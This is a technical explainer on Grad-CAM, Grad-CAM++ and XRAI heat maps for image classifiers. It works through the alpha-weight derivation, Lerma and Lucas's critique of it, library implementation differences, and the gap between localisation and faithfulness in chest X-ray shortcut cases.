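# Grad-CAM++ and XRAI: what they change in image heat maps, and whether the maps become more faithful

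## Class activation maps, Grad-CAM and the two questions asked of a heat map

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class it covers, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". A heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, overlays the picture with values that should show how much each position contributed to the score for one class. People use these maps to check a classifier because its scores come without reasons. Grad-CAM is one of the best-known methods for drawing them. Two later methods, Grad-CAM++ (2017) and XRAI (2019), aim to draw better maps, where "better" can mean two different things.

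### Feature maps

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned numbers, called a filter, across its input and computes at each position how strongly the patch under the filter matches it. The results form a new grid, called the feature map or channel of that filter. Here $A^k$ denotes the feature map of filter $k$, and $A^k_{ij}$ denotes its value, or activation, at row $i$ and column $j$. Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each later layer slides its own filters over the whole stack of feature maps from the layer before. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, and late ones to larger things such as parts of objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, treat a late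 feature map as a map of where one visual pattern is present.

Feature maps preserve position because an activation at the top left of a map depends mainly on the top left of the image. The position becomes coarser as the network shrinks its grids. In the pneumonia study *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the network reduces a 224×224-pixel X-ray to a 7×7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the same type of network turning a 320-pixel X-ray into a 10×10 grid with 1,024 feature maps. Positions are even less precise than these grid sizes suggest, because the filters cover overlapping areas at every layer, and a cell in the last grid usually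 depends on much more of the image than its own square.

Many older networks fed their last feature maps into fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input and the spatial grid is lost. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues therefore treat the last convolutional layers as the best compromise, because these layers detect meaningful patterns and still record where those patterns are in the image. The researchers found that the maps got steadily worse when they used earlier layers.

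### Class activation mapping

The ancestor of Grad-CAM is class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou and colleagues introduced for networks with one particular ending. Global average pooling replaces each feature map by its mean. A linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight and adds up the products. With $Z$ for the number of positions in the grid and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links feature map $k$ to class $c$, the class score is

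$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

(The formula leaves out a constant, the bias. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero, and they pool by summing instead of averaging, which changes only the scale.) Nothing prevents adding these terms up in the other order, first over the feature maps at each position and then over positions. The inner sum is the heat map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

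The sum of $M^c$ over the whole grid is $Z$ times the class score, so CAM divides the score exactly among the positions of the last grid. To get a picture, Zhou and colleagues enlarge the grid to the size of the image. This step is not exact, because it assumes that each cell represents the patch of image beneath it.

CAM's drawback is that it needs the special ending. To apply it to networks such as VGG, a standard image classifier, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer and the pooling, then retrained on 1.3 million images. Classification usually got 1 to 2 percentage points worse. The resulting map also explains the rebuilt network rather than the original one that somebody wanted to understand.

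### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for surgery by getting the weights from gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to an activation, $\partial S^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, measures how fast the score rises if that one activation rises a little and its neighbours stay put. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, delivers all these gradients in a single backward pass. Grad-CAM averages them over each feature map to get its channel weight:

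$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, sums, and applies a ReLU:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Finally, Grad-CAM interpolates this coarse grid up to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class; without it, their maps sometimes highlighted other things in the image and localised worse. The method works whatever layers follow the chosen one, as long as the output is differentiable, so it can also produce maps for a word in a generated caption or the answer to a question about an image.

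For a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM reduces to CAM. A toy case with two feature maps on a 2×2 grid shows why. The linear layer has weights 3 and −1, and both feature maps below have a mean of 2, so the class score is 3×2 − 1×2 = 4. Raising any one activation in the first map by 1 raises that map's mean by 0.25 and the score by 0.75. The same change in the second map lowers the score by 0.25. The gradient is therefore the same at every position in a map, so averaging the gradients doesn't change them, and the two channel weights are 0.75 and −0.25, a quarter of the linear layer's weights.

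| Position | $A^1$ | $A^2$ | CAM: $3A^1 - A^2$ | Grad-CAM before ReLU: $0.75A^1 - 0.25A^2$ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 5 |

Each Grad-CAM value before the ReLU is the CAM value divided by $Z$, which is 4 here. Colour scales run from the lowest to the highest value in a map, so dividing by $Z$ does not change the colours, but the ReLU does. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM column adds up to the class score of 4. Afterwards the total is 5, because the ReLU sets the bottom right position to zero, which makes it look irrelevant when it actually counted against the class.

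Chapagai and colleagues checked the identity on eight real chest X-rays. After rescaling, CAM and gradient-based Grad-CAM differed by at most 0.0000153, where the peak of the map was 31.25. They conclude that the map in such a network rearranges the evidence already in the score, so a clinician who sees a high score and a bright spot is seeing the same measurement in two forms.

When the network has a more complicated ending, the gradients differ from position to position, and Grad-CAM loses this variation by averaging them. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight as a partial linearisation of the rest of the network, meaning that it treats everything after the chosen layer as one linear step. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the network and the image.

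### Two complaints, and two different replies

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) criticize Grad-CAM for two faults. If a picture contains several objects of one class, the map may show one strongly and the others faintly or not at all. If it contains a single object, the map often covers only parts of it, such as part of a snake's body. They attribute both faults to the plain average of the gradients. A visual pattern that occupies few positions in its feature map contributes few large gradients, so the average over the whole grid is small and that feature map adds little to the sum. If two dogs in different poses activate different filters over areas of different size, the dog with the smaller area appears fainter in the map.

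Grad-CAM++ changes only how Grad-CAM computes its channel weights. It weights the gradients position by position and counts only the positive ones. Like Grad-CAM, it sums weighted feature maps from a late convolutional layer and enlarges the resulting coarse grid. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) places it in a direct line from CAM through Grad-CAM.

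XRAI comes from a different line of methods, although tutorials and software packages often list it alongside these. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, build on integrated gradients, which gives every pixel its own value by summing gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. XRAI adds up those values over segments, which are patches of similar pixels, and ranks the segments. It uses no channel weights and does not enlarge a feature map. Kapishnikov and colleagues compare XRAI with Grad-CAM in their experiments, and remark that Grad-CAM's smooth regions are mostly a side effect of the low-resolution layer it starts from. XRAI also produces regions, but their edges come from the colours in the photograph. Comparing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ therefore tests one altered step, while XRAI differs from both in nearly every step, which makes it harder to tell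 what caused a difference in the results.

### Localisation and faithfulness

Zhou and colleagues print CAM maps for "hen" and "briard", a breed of dog, that mark the animal's head. This partial coverage makes for a poor outline of a hen, but the network may recognise hens mainly by their heads. If so, the map correctly shows what the network used, and filling in the body would make it tidier but less faithful.

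People have confused two questions about heat maps. The first is about localisation, or how well the map overlaps the object or medical finding that people have marked. Answering it takes only the map and an annotated image, with no further use of the model. The second is about faithfulness, or how well the map matches what the model's output depended on, whether or not that is the object. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a demanding version of this second question, in which a faithful map picks out every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. Measuring faithfulness requires finding out what the model used, normally by changing the image and running the model again.

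Chest X-rays provide a case where the two questions have opposite answers. Radiographers put a small marker in the image, often an R or L, to identify the patient's right or left side. During the first year of the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt classifiers of this kind and found that their heat maps frequently highlighted the side markers, whose style differed between the two sources. To test whether the markers affected the predictions, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. A marker of the style more common in the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, the opposite swap lowered them, and the effect was larger than from swapping random patches of the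 same size. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model relied only on the marker. A faithful heat map would show one hot spot in the corner and no heat on the lungs, so it would score zero for overlap with the diseased lung. A second map, with its heat spread over the lungs, would score well but hide the model's reliance on the marker, which the hospital would need to know about. Grad-CAM does sometimes produce the first, useful kind of map. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* shows one for a COVID-19 patient, with its heat on the letter R.

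The study by Zech and colleagues shows most clearly how a mark on an X-ray can become a proxy for disease. They trained a network to tell which hospital system an X-ray came from, and its heat maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner. Because that network predicted hospitals rather than pneumonia, it doesn't prove that any pneumonia model used the token. But 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% from another, and ranking patients by hospital alone, without the images, separated sick from healthy with an AUC of 0.861 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Training would therefore reward a pneumonia model for recognising the hospital. The network that predicted hospitals didn't need the token to do so, since on average 36 of the 49 cells in the grid were each enough to identify one of the hospitals with at least 95% certainty.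 A faithful map of that network would be warm nearly everywhere, so it would be hard to display and would score badly on any test that rewards compact maps.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation with boxes around objects. They tested faithfulness separately, by covering patches of the image and checking whether the patches that changed the score were also the ones Grad-CAM had marked. Over 2,510 images the rank correlation was 0.254, which is low but higher than CAM's 0.208. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that agreement with boxes need not correlate with the actual causes of a decision, and they proposed new scores for that reason. Pham lists localisation and faithfulness as separate things to evaluate, but then describes box overlap as a sign of how precisely a map finds the regions that contributed to the model's decision. Box overlap shows this only if the model relied on what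 is in the box. That may often be nearly true for photographs of dogs, which is presumably why the two questions are so often confused.

A recent experiment on brain scans suggests that heat maps can get better at locating an object without becoming more faithful to the model. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a tumour classifier twice, once normally and once with an extra penalty that pushes Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the penalty, the hottest point fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of cases, up from 27.24%, and the share of heat inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and the third stayed at 0.57. The changes in the first two were about as large as the variation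 between test groups, so the result is better read as no clear gain than as a loss. The experiment also used only one dataset, one network and one random seed, and the penalty changed the classifier as well as its maps. Grad-CAM++ and XRAI leave the classifier unchanged, so for them the question is simply whether, given the same model and image, the new map comes closer to what the model used or only closer to the object.

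## How Grad-CAM++ weights the feature maps

### Three patches of different sizes

Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain their channel weights with an invented example. A network has three feature maps of 80 positions each, and every activation is either 1 or 0. The active positions form a patch of 15 in the first map, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, each in a different part of the image. The gradient of the class score is 1 at the active positions and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all 80 positions, so its channel weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the largest patch is 7.5 times as bright as the smallest in the heat map.

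In this example, the uneven brightness also makes the map less faithful. Every active position has the same activation and the same gradient, so each contributed equally to the score. The large patch contributed more in total because it has more positions. Its area already shows this, and Grad-CAM counts it again by making the patch brighter.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the fixed factor of 1/80 with a separate factor for each position, the alpha coefficient $\alpha^k_{ij}$. In the example, they can set it by hand. At a map's active positions, it is one divided by the sum of the map's gradients over those positions, and everywhere else it is zero. The nonzero alphas for the three maps are then 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2, so each map gets a weight of 1 and the three patches are equally bright.

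This rule only works because the gradients are all 0 or 1. If a map had positive gradients of any other size, dividing each by their sum and adding the results would still give 1, so a map that barely affects the score would get the same weight as one that determines it. A usable alpha must therefore make the weight depend on the size of the gradients. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive one from two equations.

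### The derivation

The first equation defines the channel weight as a weighted sum of positive gradients:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big).$$

$Y^c$ stands for the class score or a smooth increasing function of it. Grad-CAM is the special case in which every alpha is $1/Z$ and the ReLU is absent. The usual reason for the ReLU is that a negative gradient probably marks a feature of another class, such as a cat when the map should show a dog (Lerma and Lucas, 2022, *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*).

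The second equation comes from CAM, where the weighted sums of the feature maps add up to the class score:

$$Y^c = \sum_k w_k \sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}.$$

In a network with CAM's special ending this is a fact about the architecture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues impose it on other networks as a requirement that the weights should meet. They substitute the first equation into the second, leaving out the ReLU for now and restoring it at the end:

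$$Y^c = \sum_k\Big(\sum_{a,b}\alpha^k_{ab}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}}\Big)\Big(\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\Big).$$

To isolate a single alpha, they differentiate both sides with respect to one activation, $A^k_{ij}$. On the right, the term for map $k$ is a product of two brackets, so the product rule applies. The second bracket is the total activation of the map, which will be written $T_k$ here. It rises by 1 when $A^k_{ij}$ rises by 1. The first bracket is the channel weight. It changes because the gradient at position $(i,j)$ changes, at a rate of alpha times the second derivative. (This treats the alphas as constants and ignores any effect on the gradients at other positions.) The result is

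$$\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = w_k + T_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}.$$

They then differentiate again. The channel weight $w_k$ contributes alpha times the second derivative. The other term contributes the same amount once more, because $T_k$ rises by 1, and also a piece with the third derivative:

$$\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} = 2\,\alpha^k_{ij}\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + T_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}\frac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}.$$

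Alpha now appears in both terms on the right and nowhere else, so dividing gives

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + T_k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}.$$

Lerma and Lucas dispute several of these steps, including the constant alphas, but this is the formula that defines the method.

### Why one backward pass is enough

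Second and third derivatives for every position of every feature map would take a lot of computation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this by choosing $Y^c = \exp(S^c)$, where $S^c$ is the class score before softmax.

The choice works because most image classifiers are built from convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, which are all piecewise linear. If one activation changes by a small enough amount, no ReLU switches on or off, and the class score $S^c$ changes linearly. Its second and third derivatives are therefore zero, except where a ReLU switches, so with $Y^c = S^c$ the formula for alpha would give 0/0.

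The exponential supplies the missing curvature. Write $g$ for the gradient $\partial S^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$. The chain rule gives a first derivative of $\exp(S^c)\,g$. When $S^c$ itself has no curvature, each further differentiation just brings down another factor of $g$, so the second derivative is $\exp(S^c)\,g^2$ and the third is $\exp(S^c)\,g^3$. The factor $\exp(S^c)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + T_k\,g^3}.$$

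Everything in this expression comes from the activations and the ordinary gradient. Grad-CAM already computes both, so Grad-CAM++ costs practically the same.

*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes Grad-CAM++ as combining positive first-order gradients with second- and third-order ones. This description fits the general formula, but in a piecewise linear network the higher-order terms are only the first gradient squared and cubed, so they add no information about curvature. Some newer networks use smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU. Their class scores do have curvature, so the short formula becomes an approximation.

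Chattopadhyay and colleagues also work out the case where $Y^c$ is the softmax probability of the class. This probability falls when another class's score rises, so its second derivative involves the gradient of every class score. For a network with 1,000 classes, that means computing 1,000 gradients instead of one, so using the exponential takes much less computation.

### The short form of alpha

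Lerma and Lucas simplify the formula further by dividing its top and bottom by $g^2$:

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + G^k_{ij}}, \qquad G^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,T_k.$$

$G$ is the gradient at one position times the sum of all the map's activations. Where the gradient is zero, the original fraction is 0/0, and programs set alpha to zero. Any finite value would give the same result, because alpha is multiplied by the gradient.

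In the three-patch example, the gradient at the active positions is 1 and the activations add up to 15, 4 and 2, so those are also the values of $G$. The table compares Grad-CAM with both the hand-chosen alpha and the alpha from the formula.

| Active positions | Grad-CAM weight | Alpha chosen by hand | Weight | Alpha from the formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15/80 = 0.188 | 1/15 | 1 | 1/17 | 15/17 = 0.88 |
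| 4 | 4/80 = 0.050 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/6 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 2 | 2/80 = 0.025 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Largest to smallest | 7.5 to 1 | | 1 to 1 | | 1.8 to 1 |

The hand-picked formula equalised the patches, and the derived one mostly does the same. The 2 in its denominator keeps it from equalising them completely, and affects the smallest patch most.

In the short form, a position with a positive gradient $g$ adds alpha times $g$, or $g/(2+gT_k)$, to its map's weight. For small gradients this is about $g/2$, so the contribution grows in proportion to the gradient, as in Grad-CAM. For large gradients it levels off and never exceeds $1/T_k$. This limit is lower for maps with more total activation, which is how the formula reduces the influence of large patches. Within one map, the positions with the strongest gradients get the smallest alphas.

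The equalising therefore depends on $G$ being large compared with 2. If the gradient in the example is 0.01 instead of 1, $G$ is 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the three maps. All three alphas are then close to one half, and the largest weight is about 7.0 times the smallest, only slightly less than in Grad-CAM. Lerma and Lucas report that $G$ is usually small in real networks.

### The algorithm

With the short form, the whole method takes seven steps:

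1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Run one backward pass from the class score $S^c$ to get the gradient at every position of every feature map.
3. Add up the activations of each feature map to get $T_k$.
4. At each position, multiply the gradient by $T_k$ to get $G$, and compute alpha as $1/(2+G)$. Use zero where the gradient is zero.
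5. Set the negative gradients to zero, multiply each remaining gradient by its alpha, and add up the products over the feature map. The sum is the channel weight $w_k$.
6. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight, add the results together, and apply a ReLU.
7. Rescale the grid to run from 0 to 1 and interpolate it up to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM skips the third and fourth steps and takes a plain average in the fifth. Strictly, the fifth step should use the gradients of $\exp(S^c)$, which are $\exp(S^c)$ times the gradients of $S^c$. Lerma and Lucas point out that this factor is the same for every channel and disappears in the rescaling. They prefer to leave it out because exponentials grow fast enough to cause numerical problems.

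In the 2×2 example used earlier to compare CAM with Grad-CAM, the gradients are 0.75 in the first map and −0.25 in the second, and the activations of each map add up to 8. For the first map, $G$ is 6, alpha is 1/8, and the channel weight is 4 × 0.75/8 = 0.375. The second map has only negative gradients, so its weight is zero. The heat map is therefore 0.375 times the first feature map, with 1.5 and 0.75 in the top row and 0.75 and 0 in the bottom row.

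At the bottom left, the first feature map has an activation of 2, which raises the class score, and the second has an activation of 4, which lowers it. Grad-CAM subtracts the evidence against the class from the evidence for it and gives this position a sixth of the peak brightness. Grad-CAM++ ignores the evidence against the class and gives the position half the peak brightness. This makes the heat map less faithful in this network, because the second feature map did lower the score.

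The second map has a $G$ of −2, so the fourth step divides by zero. The fifth step would remove the position whatever its alpha, because its gradient is negative, but a program still has to guard against the division by zero.

### Networks that end in average pooling

The example with three patches depends heavily on the assumption that the gradient is zero wherever the feature map is inactive. This assumption does not hold for a common type of network.

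As in the 2×2 example, average pooling makes the gradient the same at every position, active or not. Suppose the three maps with 15, 4 and 2 active positions feed into average pooling, and the gradient is 1 at all 80 positions of each. Grad-CAM averages 80 ones and gives every map a weight of 1. The patches are equally bright, so the complaint about small patches doesn't apply here. Equal brightness is correct because each active position again adds exactly 1 to the score.

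The second network needs no correction, but Grad-CAM++ still applies its alphas of 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4. It sums over 80 positions, so the weights are 80/17, 80/6 and 80/4, or 4.7, 13.3 and 20. The smallest patch is now more than four times as bright as the largest, although the same formula treated patches nearly alike in the first network.

When the network ends in average pooling, $G$ equals the feature map's contribution to the class score. Alpha is the same at every position in the map, so the formula doesn't favor any position and only reduces the weight of the channels that contributed most. With weaker gradients, all the alphas approach one half, so the distortion shrinks and the new step has little effect.

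### The same name for different formulas in software

Most people get Grad-CAM++ from a software library, and the libraries differ in how they compute the weights. The tf-keras-vis code (*Source code for tf_keras_vis.gradcam_plus_plus*) uses powers of the first gradient, as above, but then scales the alphas of each feature map to add up to one. The formula of Chattopadhyay and colleagues doesn't include this scaling. With the scaling, the three patches are equally bright whether the gradient is zero at the inactive positions or 1 everywhere, so the modified version does better than the original in these examples.

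However, the extra step can leave the positive gradients with almost no effect on the map's weight. The sum includes the alphas of positions with negative gradients, which otherwise would not matter. If $G$ is close to −2 at one of these positions, its alpha is very large, and dividing by the sum shrinks the other alphas in the map to almost nothing.

AUCMEDI, a library for classifying medical images, normalises the alphas in the same way but computes the second and third derivatives by differentiating again. It starts from the model's output, which in many classifiers is a softmax probability. The library uses TensorFlow, which differentiates a whole grid of gradients by returning the derivative of their sum. The result at each position therefore includes that position's effects on the gradients at all other positions, while the formula uses only the position's own second derivative.

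The torch-cam documentation (Fernandez, 2020, *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient*) sets the hand-picked alpha equal to the derived one, but the two differ for the first patch, where one is 1/15 and the other is 1/17. In the denominator, the code multiplies each activation by the cube of the gradient at that activation's position, whereas the published formula uses the cube of the gradient at the position whose alpha is being computed.

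The code also seems to have a bug. It uses a mask to select the alphas it divides, but PyTorch copies values selected that way, so the original alphas appear to stay undivided. The channel weight would then be the sum of the cubed positive gradients, which gives 15, 4 and 2 for the three patches, the same 7.5 to 1 spread as in Grad-CAM.

Two studies that report results for Grad-CAM++ may therefore have tested different weights, so readers can safely compare them only if both studies name their software.

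### One number per channel

In all these versions alpha varies by position, but the fifth step adds the weighted gradients into a single number for each channel. Grad-CAM++ then multiplies the whole feature map by that number. The variation in alpha therefore affects how much each channel contributes to the heat map, but it cannot make one position brighter than another within a channel.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) objects to Grad-CAM because each weighted feature map has to keep the relative magnitudes of the original, and its pattern of positive and negative values can only stay the same or flip. The same objection applies to Grad-CAM++, except that the signs cannot flip if the activations come after a ReLU, as they usually do. In that case, neither the activations nor the channel weights can be negative, so the ReLU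 at the end of the algorithm removes nothing.

In a picture with two dogs, the effect of this weighting depends on which channels respond to each dog. Suppose first that each dog occupies a single position and both activate the same channel, with a value of 10 for the left dog and 2 for the right. The channel then adds five times as much heat to the left dog as to the right, whatever its weight. If no other channel matters for the class, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produce identical heat maps after rescaling.

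The left dog still gets more heat even when the gradient is larger at the right dog. Suppose the gradient is 0.1 at the left dog and 0.4 at the right. The total activation is 12, so $G$ is 1.2 at the left and 4.8 at the right, and the channel weight is 0.1/3.2 + 0.4/6.8, or about 0.09. Nearly two thirds of that weight comes from the right dog, but most of the heat it adds falls on the left dog. The heat is 0.90 on the left and 0.18 on the right, still a ratio of five to one.

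A method can change the balance within a channel only if it keeps a separate weight for each position. *LayerCAM*, a later method aimed at finer localisation, does this without alphas. In the version that Fernandez implements, it multiplies each activation by its own positive gradient and sums the products over the channels. The left dog then gets 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the right dog 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so both are clearly visible.

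The dogs may excite different channels, as in the example with three patches, perhaps because one is sitting and the other is running. Grad-CAM++ can then raise the weight of the running dog's channel relative to the sitting dog's, which makes the running dog, the fainter of the two, brighter. How much brighter it gets still depends on the size of $G$ and on whether the gradients vanish away from the dog.

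Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that Grad-CAM++ explains several objects of one class in a single image, and *Explaining What Machines See* repeats the claim without qualification. The algorithm supports the claim only for objects that excite different channels. Two dogs of the same breed in the same pose will probably excite many of the same filters. If the responses are equally strong, Grad-CAM already shows both dogs, and if one is much weaker, neither method can correct the imbalance within those channels. In most real photographs, the objects will share some channels but not others, so experiments are needed to find out how often Grad-CAM++ helps.

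The same reasoning applies to the other complaint about Grad-CAM, that it marks only parts of a single object. If one filter responds to a snake's head and another to its body, reweighting their channels can highlight more of the snake. But if a single filter responds strongly to the head and weakly to the body, reweighting its channel leaves the head brighter by the same ratio.

The weights don't depend on whether a patch belongs to an object. If a filter responds to the side marker on a chest X-ray and raises the score for COVID-19, Grad-CAM++ can make that small marker more prominent in the heat map, just as it can with a small dog in a photo.

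## Whether the higher-order terms or the positive gradients do the work

Grad-CAM++ changes Grad-CAM's channel weights in two ways. It multiplies each gradient by an alpha, and it discards the negative gradients. People who describe the method usually credit the first change. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), for example, attributes its improved localisation to the higher-order derivative terms. Lerma and Lucas think that the second change does most of the work. To separate the two, they use an intermediate method, Grad-CAM+, which sets the negative gradients to zero and then takes Grad-CAM's plain average:

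$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big).$$

Some existing software already implemented Grad-CAM+ under the name Grad-CAM. A study that compares "Grad-CAM" with Grad-CAM++ may therefore have used Grad-CAM+ as an unreported baseline, in which case it tested only the effect of the alphas.

### The derivation does not determine the alphas

Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive alpha from the requirement that the weighted feature maps add up to the class score. Lerma and Lucas object that this gives only one equation per class, but an unknown alpha for every position in every feature map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps of 14×14 positions, so one equation would have to determine 100,352 alphas. It cannot determine even two. If a single map has two positions, a total activation of 3, gradients of 1 and a score of 6, the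 equation holds for any two alphas that sum to 2, such as 1 and 1 or 5 and −3.

The derivation appears to get around this by differentiating, which gives a separate equation for each position. But it treats the alphas as constants, even though they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides with $\alpha$ held fixed, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ instead of the correct $\alpha = x$.

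Even if the alphas were constant, the differentiated equation would lack the cross-derivatives, which describe how changing one activation can change the gradients at other positions and in other feature maps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention that they use only the diagonal terms, as a reason their method needs little computation. With the exponential and a piecewise linear class score, the cross-derivative for two positions is $\exp(S^c)$ times the product of their gradients, so the dropped terms are of the same order of magnitude as the ones they keep. For each position in VGG-16's last layer, the derivation keeps one second derivative and drops about 100,000.

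The resulting weights don't satisfy the equation they are derived from. In the 2×2 example used earlier, the class score is 4, so the weighted feature maps should add up to $e^4$. With the factor $\exp(S^c)$ restored, Grad-CAM++ gives the first map a weight of $0.375e^4$ and the second a weight of zero. The first map's activations total 8, so the sum is $3e^4$, three times the required value.

Lerma and Lucas also object to the choice of $\exp(S^c)$. Any smooth increasing function would be allowed, including $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ for any positive $\lambda$, and this changes the alphas to

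$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda G^k_{ij}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is close to zero, all the alphas are about one half and the method becomes Grad-CAM+. When $\lambda$ is very large, a position with a positive gradient contributes about $1/(\lambda T_k)$ to its map's weight, so the size of the gradient stops mattering. Grad-CAM++ sets $\lambda$ to 1, but the derivation gives no reason to choose that value.

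### In VGG-16 the alphas are nearly constant

Lerma and Lucas also measured what the formula does in practice, since it could be useful even if its derivation is wrong. They ran a sample image through VGG-16 and computed $G$, the gradient times the map's total activation, in the last convolutional layer. Excluding outliers, most values of $G$ lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the alphas ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. (The two ranges don't quite match, since $1/(2+G)$ would run from 0.47 to 0.56 for those values of $G$.) They report the same pattern for every image they tried. They also plotted the alphas for 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers, and these too clustered around one half.

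If every alpha were one half, each Grad-CAM++ channel weight would be half the sum of the positive gradients. Grad-CAM+ divides the same sum by $Z$ instead, so the two heat maps would be identical after rescaling.

At these values, Grad-CAM++ does little to equalise the three patches in the example. A gradient of 0.01 puts $G$ for the largest patch at the top of the range measured in VGG-16, and the ratio between the largest and smallest weights is still 7.0 to 1, compared with 7.5 to 1 for both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM+. Setting $\lambda$ to 100 would restore the ratio of 1.8 to 1 that Grad-CAM++ gives when the gradient is 1. So whether Grad-CAM++ evens out the patches depends on an arbitrary constant and on the scale of the network's scores.

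VGG-16 passes its last feature maps to fully connected layers. For a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the weight has a simple closed form. Let $w$ be the linear layer's weight for a channel and $\bar{A}$ the mean activation of its feature map. The gradient at every position is $w/Z$ and the total activation is $Z\bar{A}$, so $G$ equals $w\bar{A}$, the channel's contribution to the class score. For positive $w$, adding up $Z$ equal terms gives

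$$w_k = Z\cdot\frac{1}{2+w\bar{A}}\cdot\frac{w}{Z} = \frac{w}{2+w\bar{A}},$$

and for negative $w$ the ReLU makes the weight zero.

These networks usually have hundreds or thousands of channels, so most channels add little to the score. If 1,000 channels each added 0.02 to make a score of 20, every positive $w$ would be divided by 2.02, and the heat map would match that of Grad-CAM+. A channel that added 1 would have its $w$ divided by 3, so it would appear about a third dimmer than in Grad-CAM+. The alphas therefore make a visible difference only when a few channels supply much of the score.

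### Three methods on the same images

To compare the methods, Lerma and Lucas multiplied each image by its heat map, which darkens the low-scoring parts, and fed the result back to VGG-16. They then divided the network's class probability with one method's map by its class probability with the other's. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a ratio of 1.5 in favour of the first method.

They averaged the ratios with a geometric mean, so a ratio of 2 on one image cancels a ratio of one half on another. An ordinary mean would give 1.25 and falsely indicate an improvement. They used the 4,219 images from ImageNetV2 for which the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5.

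| Comparison | Gradients of scores before softmax | Gradients of scores after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

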